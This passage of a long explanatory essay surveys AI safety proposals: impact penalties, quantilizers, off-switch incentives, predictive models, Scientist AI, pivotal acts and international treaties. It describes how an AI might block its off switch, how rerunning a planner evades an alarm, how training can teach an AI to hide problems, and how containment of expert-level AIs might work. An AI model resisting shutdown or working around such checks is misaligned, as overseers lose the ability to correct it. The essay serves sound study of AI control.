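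An impact penalty is hard to apply to a pivotal act because the act is meant to have a large impact. If the penalty's weight, λ, is high enough to prevent a takeover, it probably prevents the act too. The team would have to exempt the effects it wants, which requires describing them accurately. This is easier if the AI only designs something and people build it, although the design itself can then cause the damage.

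The dath ilan rules add a separate checker that answers only yes or no to questions such as "Does this plan have effects beyond a year?" Its answers can raise an alarm, but the planner never sees them. The team can easily lose this protection by rerunning the planner until the alarm stays silent, because that amounts to searching for plans that get past the alarm.

### Familiar means and limited effort

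Conservatism is the idea that a cautious AI would use an ordinary banana whenever one will do, rather than engineer a special one. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are good examples and 4, 14 and 28 are bad ones. "Odd numbers" fits, but so does "primes from 3 to 19", which is almost as simple and includes far fewer other numbers. A conservative learner picks the narrower rule. After seeing twenty burritos, it makes a twenty-first much like them, so it doesn't need to see a poisonous burrito to avoid making one. But it will struggle with any job that has no precedent, such as copying a strawberry cell by cell.

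The AI should also settle for a solution that is good enough, because extreme solutions tend to have extreme side effects. A rule to accept any plan that scores above a threshold doesn't ensure this. If the task is to paint a car, for example, the rule would also accept a plan to build a second AI that tries as hard as it can to paint the car.

The quantilizer puts both ideas into mathematics. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed it for cases like a trading program that wants to make money and doesn't care whether it crashes the market, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. It works like this:

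1. Start with a distribution of actions that the team trusts, such as the things a person might do.
2. Rank the actions by the AI's goal, even though the goal is imperfect.
3. Keep the best fraction *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, with the same relative odds as in the original distribution.

With *q* = 1 the AI just imitates the trusted distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

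### What the quantilizer guarantees

If the trusted distribution gives an action the probability p(a), the quantilizer gives it at most p(a)/q. So for any kind of harm that can't be negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

The limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. No other method that keeps to the same limit for every possible kind of harm has a higher expected score on the AI's goal.

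Suppose one trusted plan in a million causes a disaster. With *q* = 0.01, the chance of a disaster is at most one in ten thousand, even if every disastrous plan is among the best 1%. This is an excellent guarantee for a job that one person in a hundred would do well.

Now suppose only one plan in a billion achieves the pivotal act, and that those plans rank highest:

| *q* | Chance of disaster is at most | Chance that the plan works |
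|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 (no guarantee) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 1 (no guarantee) | 1 |

While the guarantee holds, the upper limit on the chance of disaster is a thousand times the chance of success. Changing *q* can't improve this ratio, because the ratio depends only on how common disasters and successes are in the trusted distribution. To be sure of success with at most a 1% chance of disaster, the team would need a distribution in which only one plan in 100 billion is disastrous. Confirming that by testing would take about 300 billion harmless trials.

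The limit is for the worst case, in which the harmful plans all score highly, so it doesn't prove that a quantilizer would cause a disaster. But Yudkowsky argues that the harm is concentrated in plans powerful enough for a pivotal act, and the quantilizer is not evidence against this.

Computing power isn't the obstacle to building a quantilizer. A team can get nearly the same effect by drawing 1/*q* plans and taking the best, which is the best-of-*n* method that Gao and colleagues studied. The same limit on harm applies. At one cent a plan, a billion plans would cost $10 million. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair when choosing one plan in a billion but a little harsh when choosing one in a hundred.

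A team could try to split the act into five steps, each of which one in a hundred ordinary plans would achieve. If only individual steps can cause harm, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total chance is at most 5 × 100 in a million, or one in 2,000. But if the combination of steps can also cause harm, the limit grows by a factor of 100⁵, or ten billion, and again guarantees nothing.

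Imagine a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 that decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. If another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and later runs the result as a program, a million individually harmless choices could form the code of a hostile AI. Nobody expects this particular accident, but it shows that the assumption that harmless steps are also harmless in combination can fail.

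The trusted distribution may also be less safe than it looks. Ordinary actions can have large good and bad effects that cancel out on average, and a quantilizer might multiply the bad effects without multiplying the good ones. In practice, the distribution would come from a model that imitates people imperfectly, so the guarantee would depend on how accurate the imitation is.

### No models of people

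Arbital uses the term "behaviorist genie" for an AI that might understand materials well enough to invent nanotechnology but would know almost nothing about its operators' minds. Such an AI would find it very hard to manipulate people. Arbital's *Limited AGI* classes this as a limit on the AI's abilities, whereas a penalty on side effects also has to change the AI's goals. This limit is an advantage in a rushed project because it would still give some protection if the AI's goal turned out to be wrong.

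Under the dath ilan rules, the AI should learn only what its task requires and reason about each subject separately, so that it isn't thinking about its operators while designing a robot arm. It also shouldn't contain a full description of human values, because a single sign error could make it pursue the opposite of what people want.

Limiting an AI to one task seems to be the part of these proposals with the least formal work behind it. One open problem listed on Arbital is how to build an AI that would never know, or want to know, what is in your basement. A simpler difficulty in an emergency is that the most capable models learned from human writing and contain a lot of knowledge about people. A team could train a new model on physics and chemistry alone, much as researchers have trained programs to predict the shapes of proteins. That model would be safer in this respect, but it probably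 couldn't plan a pivotal act, and six months is a short time to test whether it could.

The rule also conflicts with the other two emergency proposals, which both need an AI that understands people. Christiano argued with Yudkowsky about this in the comments on Arbital's page, pointing out that an AI that asks a person before every important decision will soon need more human time than anyone has, especially if the person needs advice from other AIs that also have to ask. He would have the AI predict the person's answer and check only occasionally. If the AI that always asks was safe, the one that predicts should cause a catastrophe only when it predicts badly, and it doesn't have to predict very well to avoid killing the user.

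Yudkowsky replied that this assumes most of the problem is already solved, because nobody has a design whose only danger is mistaken predictions. A search for proposals that people would approve could also find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them. He thought it was plausibly much easier to get a low-impact AI to make a burrito than to get one to predict everything people would think about burritos. He is probably right about burritos, but an AI's designs for a pivotal act have to work in a world full of people who may resist, so somebody has to predict what those people will do. The team could make those predictions itself.

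### Accepting correction

Suppose an AI scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 for being off, and loses 0.1 points for blocking its off switch. If somebody reaches for the switch, the AI gets 0.9 by blocking it and 0 by giving in. If the team instead awards 2 points for shutting down, the AI will try to get somebody to press the switch. Armstrong proposed awarding exactly what the AI expects to lose by shutting down, so that it expects the same score either way. The AI then has no reason to block the switch or to get somebody to press it. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working, so it may leave the switch out of any helper it builds.

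MIRI spent years looking for something better. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Soares said that MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict between pursuing a goal well and accepting shutdown was only superficial, but had failed to do so.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, brought up an AI that doesn't know what people want and tries to find out. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI stops listening once it has decided what people want, and Shah agreed that it wouldn't then let you switch it off. This is fine if the AI has learned the right goal, but Soares pointed out that the off switch is there in case it has learned the wrong one.

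A more recent design gives the AI five scores in strict order, so that no gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact, and finally doing the task. The design has been proven to work exactly in a simple one-round game. The guarantee also extends to AIs that create other AIs, if the AI has learned every score accurately and plans well. This is progress on the problem MIRI couldn't solve, but a team would still have to use examples to teach a neural network what deference is, and do it quickly.

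The dath ilan rules also require an off switch in everything the AI makes. Otherwise, switching off the AI would not stop the things it has made.

### Asking a predictor

A team might avoid some of these problems by building an AI that has no task and only predicts what it would observe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explores how to use such a system safely. The paper treats a language model as if it were predicting what a set of cameras will record, where the "cameras" are whatever process collected its training text. A prompt describes something the cameras have already recorded, and the model predicts what they will record next.

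To get alignment research, the team could describe a good researcher starting a project and have the model predict the paper that appears a year later. To predict it well, the model has to infer what the researcher would have discovered. Repeating this could give the team the results of many years of research without the brain scanning that Arbital's fifty researchers would need. Hubinger and colleagues think this is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models, partly because a goal as simple as prediction is easier to instil.

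The main danger is that the model may predict something written by another AI. Suppose the team asks for a brilliant alignment paper from 2035. Say there is a 10% chance that superhuman AI is writing such papers by then, and that it is 100 times as likely as people to produce one this good. The chance that an AI wrote the paper is then

(0.1 × 100) / (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 92%.

If that AI is hostile, a faithful prediction of its paper could be hostile too, and this risk grows with the quality of the paper the team asks for. The team can describe a world in which people clearly did the work, but only through observations, and an observation such as a dated web page might be fake. The same observation can also lead to different predictions from different models. If Hubinger leaves the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might predict that he is going home to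 his family, while a model with data showing that he grew up there might predict that there has been an earthquake.

An early AGI makes this harder. The closer the world is to superhuman AI, the more likely an impressive text from next year is to have an AI author. Asking the model about the recent past is safer, but it limits the model to what people could plausibly have done by then.

### Scientist AI

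Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants a predictor that estimates what is true and not what somebody would write. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in 2025. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have since worked out a formal argument for its safety, most of them at Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. The system has three stages:

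1. It rewrites its training data so that most sentences become records of who claimed what. Only measurements, proofs and the like count as facts.
2. It learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given this evidence. It can also suggest intermediate statements that explain its answer.
3. Before it releases an answer, it estimates whether doing so would cause harm, and stays silent if the risk is too high.

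An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "I don't want to die" learns to write such things, whereas Scientist AI should learn only that somebody wrote it. Its training also never rewards an answer for what happens after people read it, so it doesn't directly favour answers that steer events.

The last stage compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer. If the risk is one in a million without the answer and one in ten thousand with it, the difference is about 4.6. With a threshold of 2.3, which allows roughly a tenfold increase in the odds, the system withholds the answer.

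The safety proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare. To cause a disaster despite this check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As a rough illustration, if it had to get 40 particular yes/no questions wrong and each error were a coin toss, the chance would be about one in a trillion. The proof also assumes that training doesn't push towards these rare predictors, which is why the rule about rewards matters so much. Bengio and colleagues argue for both assumptions but don't prove that a real neural network would satisfy them.

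The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or dangers that can't be inferred from the data. Honest mistakes are a serious gap for a pivotal act, because a team would probably have another program propose thousands of plans and use the predictor to find one that looks effective and safe. Such a search favours plans whose danger the predictor has underestimated, even if its errors are innocent. The combined system would also be choosing actions to reach a goal, though the predictor itself is honest. Bengio and colleagues intend to keep any such agency in ordinary code that people can inspect, which helps, but people would still have to understand the plan.

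Their work since 2025 is mostly theory. The 2026 paper gives the requirements for rewriting the data but no finished algorithm, so a team couldn't just follow it during an emergency. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a more modest use, in which the predictor supervises another AI. If an agent tries to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer checks them against safety limits before allowing the installation. A hurried team could build a crude version of this with an existing language model, but that version would lack the special training that the safety argument depends on.

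### Do useful plans require dangerous reasoning?

Shah and Yudkowsky both think that a world-changing plan needs what they call consequentialist reasoning, which means forecasting what will happen, noticing obstacles and finding ways around them. They also agree that AI will reason this way and that this could be catastrophic. They disagree about whether limits like the ones above can keep such an AI safe for long enough.

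One limit is to have the AI only describe a plan and leave people to carry it out. Yudkowsky thinks this barely helps, because he doubts people can check any plan powerful enough to matter. His example is a plan to email DNA sequences to a laboratory and then mix the proteins that come back. Shah replies that a disastrous plan would have to fool everyone who carries it out, so the AI would have to be smarter to cause a disaster this way than by acting directly. Several measures like this might keep AI safe up to the level of capability that a pivotal act requires.

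Yudkowsky complains that optimists get their hope from vague descriptions of how AI will "help with alignment". They can imagine a recipe for nanotechnology when asked whether the AI is powerful, but only a hint to a mathematician when asked whether it is safe. He asked for a concrete example, and Shah gave three. An AI could label the parts of a neural network in words people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave. None of these obviously needs an AI that makes long-term plans about the world.

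Yudkowsky accepted that these were concrete but didn't think they would be enough. He has a long list of similar ideas and expects about one in twenty to work. Even a perfect view inside an AI might show only that it was planning to kill everyone, not how to stop it. Shah answered that engineers could train the AI on the inputs that his third tool finds. The earlier evidence on reward hacking suggests that this would sometimes work and sometimes teach the AI to hide the problem.

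Yudkowsky and Shah also discuss whether prediction is any safer. Yudkowsky applies his argument about simulated planning to science: a model that predicts what scientists will write about a new discovery has to do the science itself, so he expects it to contain something goal-directed. Shah agrees that being trained only to predict doesn't make a model safe. But he notes that people do science without trying to take over the world for the sake of better science. The ability to plan doesn't determine what the plans are for, and he thinks people who argue for doom often assume a bad goal and then show that it leads to disaster.

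Yudkowsky replied three months later by citing two known problems in reward learning: an AI can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training, and human feedback contains systematic mistakes. The experiments on misplaced coins and over-optimised rewards support him on both, but they don't show that the result is always fatal. Shah had already accepted that such failures were possible, but objected to treating them as nearly certain.

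Yudkowsky predicted that models trained on text and then on human ratings would not learn to reason like a good engineer before some other kind of AI ended the world. That now looks wrong, since language models speed up AI research and write original proofs that leading journals accept. He could fairly reply that developers now also train them on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to the game-playing AI he worried about. Still, these systems do a lot of work that once seemed to need a dangerous mind, and they haven't caused a catastrophe. This favours Shah's view that AI becomes useful before it causes disaster, though nobody has yet tried to use one of these systems to carry out a pivotal act.

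Shah suspected that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about how much a team can learn from practice. Both accept that a team gets only one first attempt with an AI it can't control. Shah thinks experiments on weaker systems will teach the team a good deal about that attempt. Yudkowsky compares the attempt to launching a new rocket, where early failures mostly teach engineers that the problem is harder than they had hoped, and where surprises are usually bad because the forces are so large.

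## Acting alone, by agreement, or not at all

If the first attempt goes well and a team has a limited AI that follows instructions, someone still has to decide what to tell it to do. The team could order it to stop every other project, use it to persuade governments to act, or give it ordinary work and hope that safer AI gradually makes the world safer. The choice matters before the AI exists, because other developers and governments will react to what they think the team intends.

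### The case for one group acting

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch opposes unilateral action, but he had heard the argument for it from dozens of people and set it out fairly in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022):

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless people align it very carefully.
2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
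3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware the other projects depend on, for example with drones that carry small electromagnetic pulse devices.

Critch accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. The best argument for the third is timing. Suppose five other developers can build a catastrophic AI, and each has a 2% chance of doing so in any given month. The chance that none of them does is about 74% over three months (0.98¹⁵) and about 30% over a year (0.98⁶⁰). These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a treaty that takes a year to negotiate may come too late.

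In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that the danger would remain even if every developer's AGI followed orders. Any owner could tell an AGI to hide, build automated factories underground or far from Earth, improve itself and then attack. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. The nuclear standoff has lasted so far with nine nuclear-armed states. If each AGI owner had a 1% chance per year of giving the order, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred.

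One reader thought Herd's argument contradicted itself. If whoever attacks first wins, a pivotal act can't be so hard, because it needs the same capabilities. Herd agreed about the capabilities but replied that an act can be possible and still be bloody. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to make tiny robots that melt GPUs. It would have to sabotage rival projects through their software and then monitor everyone closely, which might fail or start a nuclear war. Decent people would hesitate to order this, so the person who finally did it might be the worst of the owners.

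After two days of discussion, Herd came to expect that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act anyway. Herd hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AGI widely so that other governments accept it, and use as little force as possible to enforce it. Although these groups would be acting alone, the plan depends on other governments' consent.

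### What the plan does before anyone acts

Critch objects mainly to the years of preparation. He argues that a laboratory that plans to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people willing to do that, and other organisations will stop trusting it. As it grows, its staff will stop trusting each other, and some will leave and reveal the plan. Competitors who hear about it will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the laboratory does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can interfere.

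He thinks humanity should have weapons that can destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AGI developers are the wrong people to build them. A developer will probably produce other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

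John Wentworth replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He argued that the world had not banned it, even though everyone knows what a plague is, scientists have demonstrated the danger, and there is no giant economic incentive behind the research. He thought that planning to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, which would outweigh any harm from other people's reactions. Critch answered that nobody can count the benefits of acting without also counting the consequences of preparing to act. A year later, Wentworth conceded that the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping AI capabilities work.

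The proposals differ mainly in their estimates of how likely an agreement is. Suppose fear and distrust would halve a unilateral plan's chance of success. If that chance starts at 10% and the chance of an agreement is 0.1%, acting alone still has a 5% chance, fifty times that of an agreement. If the chances are instead 30% and 20%, acting alone has only a 15% chance, and the team should try for an agreement.

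Another reader asked what the team would do the day after it destroyed everyone's GPUs. Every government would treat the team as an enemy, and countries would start rebuilding their chip factories. To stop them, the AI would have to defeat or win over every army in the world, and the team would in effect become the world government. Someone suggested, only as an illustration, long-lasting nanomachines that destroy GPUs and do little else. The reader expected people to design chips that the machines wouldn't recognise as GPUs.

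A task-directed system could destroy the world's GPUs, but stopping people from replacing them would have to continue indefinitely. A team that acts alone would need either an AI with open-ended duties or some other way to enforce the result.

One commenter proposed as a compromise that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who happen to be able to carry one out should do so. This would cause less fear in advance, but it would leave an extremely dangerous decision to people who had deliberately not prepared for it.

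### Pivotal processes

Two months later, Critch suggested pursuing the same goal but dividing the work among several institutions. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which people make the whole internet far more secure and install a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. Critch thinks a process is safer because it changes the world a piece at a time, and more practical because it alarms fewer people, though he doesn't promise that it would succeed.

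Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning all GPUs to be open about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan only sounds less frightening. Other readers objected that a device that can tell a rogue AI from an ordinary program would have to be complicated, so a clever AI could probably hack it. They also said that a non-nuclear pulse weapon probably still needs an explosive, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile, perhaps into Russia or China.

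These objections are strong against the example, which Critch had said needed many more details, but weaker against the idea of dividing the work. Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness also applies to his own position, since he has never said which pivotal act he would choose.

A commenter on Critch's first essay described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while a world ruler would need no superintelligence. Everyone else needs some of both. A team with less cooperation needs a more powerful AI, which is harder to control. For example, a fairly weak AI could help to inspect data centres if their owners let the inspectors in, but if the owners refuse, the AI has to be strong enough to get in without permission.

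### Christiano's gradual alternative

Christiano doubts there will be a single decisive act. He wants aligned AI to do nearly everything that unaligned AI could do, and about as well. This includes running factories, managing armies, researching alignment, enforcing agreements between laboratories and forecasting new dangers. People with such AI could hold their own against a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. They would meet each new danger with defences, laws and treaties, and perhaps eventually a strong world government. He disagrees with what he takes to be MIRI's view, that such a government is more likely to come from a laboratory taking over the world than from gradual political change.

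He also thinks calendar time is misleading here, because if aligned AIs can do a century's worth of thinking and negotiating in two years, what people normally manage in two years is a poor guide to what the world could arrange.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that having equally capable AI isn't enough for defenders if attackers have the advantage. A defence that stops 99% of attempts to kill everyone has only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred in a row. Christiano answered that people already live with terrorists who would like to do enormous damage, and that the balance between attack and defence will shift gradually, giving people time to respond. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about speed. If one AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within days, other AIs' skill at many ordinary jobs wouldn't help. If powerful AIs instead arrive in a world already full of slightly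 weaker ones, each will have much less left to seize.

So far, events look more like Christiano's picture, since several companies have had similar systems at each stage. But his alternative requires aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI at almost everything, and in 2026 he estimated that no current approach to controlling superintelligence had a better than even chance of working. A team with only a limited AI can't follow his whole plan, but it could use the AI for some of the jobs on his list, such as checking whether other developers keep an agreement.

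### Who would hold the power

An AI that reliably does what its owners want makes them extremely powerful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a trade-off between the risk that misaligned AGI takes over the world and the risk that a few people use aligned AGI to do so. Many methods that reduce the first risk probably increase the second, because people can't carry out a long, complicated plan with an AI that doesn't follow instructions.

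Aligning the AI with everyone's interests would avoid this only in theory, because anyone who can retrain the model can use the methods that aligned it to replace its goals. Corrigibility makes replacing them easier, since an AI that accepts correction from whoever controls it will also accept it from a thief, or from a dictator who has threatened the engineers.

Limiting the AI to one task helps somewhat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention limited goals as one way developers might reduce the risk of an AI takeover without making misuse more likely. But the limits apply to how the AI carries out an order, and its owners can always give it another one. Disabling everyone else's AI is also a very large transfer of power. The team could promise to switch its AI off afterwards, but outsiders couldn't be sure it would.

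They put more hope in governance, because many measures reduce both risks. Independent testing before release can catch an AI with bad goals as well as one that criminals could easily use. Slowing the race gives developers less reason to be reckless and governments more time to decide who may control the resulting AI. A secret plan to act alone gives up most of this protection.

### How rival states would respond

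A government that thought a foreign laboratory was about to disable its computers would have good reason to act first. It might sabotage the project, bomb the data centre or steal the model. *Against racing to AGI* refers to a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only level five would keep out a determined and well-funded state. War is more likely if the AI's owners can't convincingly promise not to use it to dominate everyone else.

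*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed turning this threat into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and with missiles as a last resort. Every government would know this, so none would try. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that threatening sabotage costs less than racing and is less likely to fail.

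If MAIM worked, it would give every major power a veto over a pivotal act. A team that needed a huge data centre could hardly hide it, and a rival wouldn't know whether the AI inside was going to end the danger or conquer the world.

*Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons why the system might not be stable:

- As AI improves the defences of data centres, sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, which would leave only missiles.
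- A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous model there.
- Deterrence works only if all the important governments believe in it, and somebody may not have got the message.
- Better algorithms and chips will eventually let people train dangerous models without a large, visible data centre.
- Countries might build AIs to outmanoeuvre their rivals, and so train them to seek power.

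Several other critics, including David Abecassis of MIRI, share the worry about stability. But racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote this paper, can't say which risk is greater. They think deterrence might be worth considering if a catastrophe seemed close, because it could buy time even if it didn't last.

They have more confidence in cooperation, and they explain why with a simple game between two countries. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one of them:

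| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view that favours racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Their own view | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the second row, the best choice depends on the rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

5p > 3p + (1 − p),

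which is true when *p* is more than one third. The numbers are only meant to put the outcomes in order, so the one third isn't a real estimate.

The argument depends mostly on the 5. In an earlier version of their table, that number was 3 and the others were the same, so racing was never worse than holding back and was sometimes better. They raised it to 5 because cooperation and deterrence could reduce the dangers that remain when nobody races. The argument therefore requires cooperation that makes AI safer and that each side can verify.

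### A treaty to stop

Abecassis and others at MIRI have drafted an agreement of this kind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The main rules are:

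- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs permission, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

These limits would make it illegal to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The 16-chip limit fits the other limits quite well. If each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴.

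The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too, but better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with 10²² operations in a little over four years, and would no longer need permission. One large discovery could shorten that time by years. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make it easier to monitor.

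They would enforce the agreement with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and then with whatever other means countries have for disrupting a dangerous project. This is close to what Critch wanted, because governments would hold the power to shut down a runaway project, under rules they had agreed on. It also answers many of Yudkowsky's questions about who would monitor the computers and how.

The proposal is a big change from MIRI's 2017 plan. Both aim to gain time for people to solve alignment properly, but the new proposal relies on governments and inspectors instead of a limited AGI. The paper doesn't mention pivotal acts, but its objection to automating alignment research suggests one reason for the change. Early AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. An AGI built to perform a pivotal act would have the same problem.

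Scher and colleagues argue that having no agreement would be worse than the risk that all this monitoring helps authoritarian governments. They expect that, without an agreement, between one and ten people would control the first superintelligence. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow and having several countries share control of them.

They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and that half measures wouldn't last long. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

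The draft is also weaker now than when it was written. It is meant to take effect before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once such models exist, inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's work suggests that an agreement signed now would need some of these more intrusive controls on use.

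### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own proposal in July 2026, as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. America makes only wise decisions in it, and other countries behave as they normally would. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by one of its contributors, it also starts with a deal between the United States and China, but the deal is meant to let AI advance safely:

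1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models there, below a limit on capability that both countries raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause, with AIs about as able as the best human experts, and spend years using billions of them to work on alignment and other problems.
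4. Around 2040, if people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes later.

The plan doesn't call for a longer pause, because agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors would also miss some chips. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of all chips, which leaves 15,000 hidden out of every million. At the speed assumed above, 15,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in about 37 hours. The group calculates that a secret project using the hidden chips would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, the decades-long halt that MIRI's staff propose might last long enough for a secret project to gain that advantage, unless the ban on research slowed the project too.

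In return, Plan A accepts a risk that Scher and colleagues refuse to take, which is building AIs as clever as the best human experts before anyone knows whether they are aligned. The AIs would work in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did, and guards would search visitors for USB drives. The contributor says that, with enough care, these measures should contain an AI at the level of top human experts, but that they wouldn't contain a superintelligence.

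Plan A would provide most of what MIRI once wanted from a pivotal act, including the centuries of research, without requiring any single group to seize control. But the equipment for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to develop, so it couldn't be ready if the world had only six months' warning of AGI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before negotiating, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

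### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments to help set the pace, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

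He still thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable. He argues that it could let authoritarian states get ahead and would delay great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, the United States can't slow down enough without an agreement.

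Amodei's most specific proposal is that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this using the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might improve. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would delay superintelligence by 37 days in the same model. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

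Amodei had hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two. If the line between those two results continues straight, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months for every new model. This is a rough guess, since nobody has shown that it does.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Starting one training run late may gain much less than six weeks of extra time overall if the research behind it continues. The delay could still help if the company used the time to fix a particular problem.

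Critics wanted a much greater slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September essay to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and offering to slow down to 50. After reading the sequel, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of ability, and six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

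Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the head of the company winning the race should set the pace. The question applies even more strongly to anyone planning a pivotal act. A company that sets its own pace can change it when a competitor catches up, and the public has no say in either decision. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this by giving the government a role.

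In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre gave only a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay by at least a year the arrival of AI that outdoes top experts. Oscar combined the panel's forecasts with the AI Futures Project's dates, assuming that pacing is equally likely however soon that AI would otherwise arrive. This made the median date seven to nine months later, a delay slightly longer than the whole of Armstrong's emergency.

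## Choosing among the proposals when time is short

An extra seven to nine months would be enough for some emergency plans but not for others. The three proposals differ most in how much has to exist before the emergency begins and how soon a mistake would become apparent.

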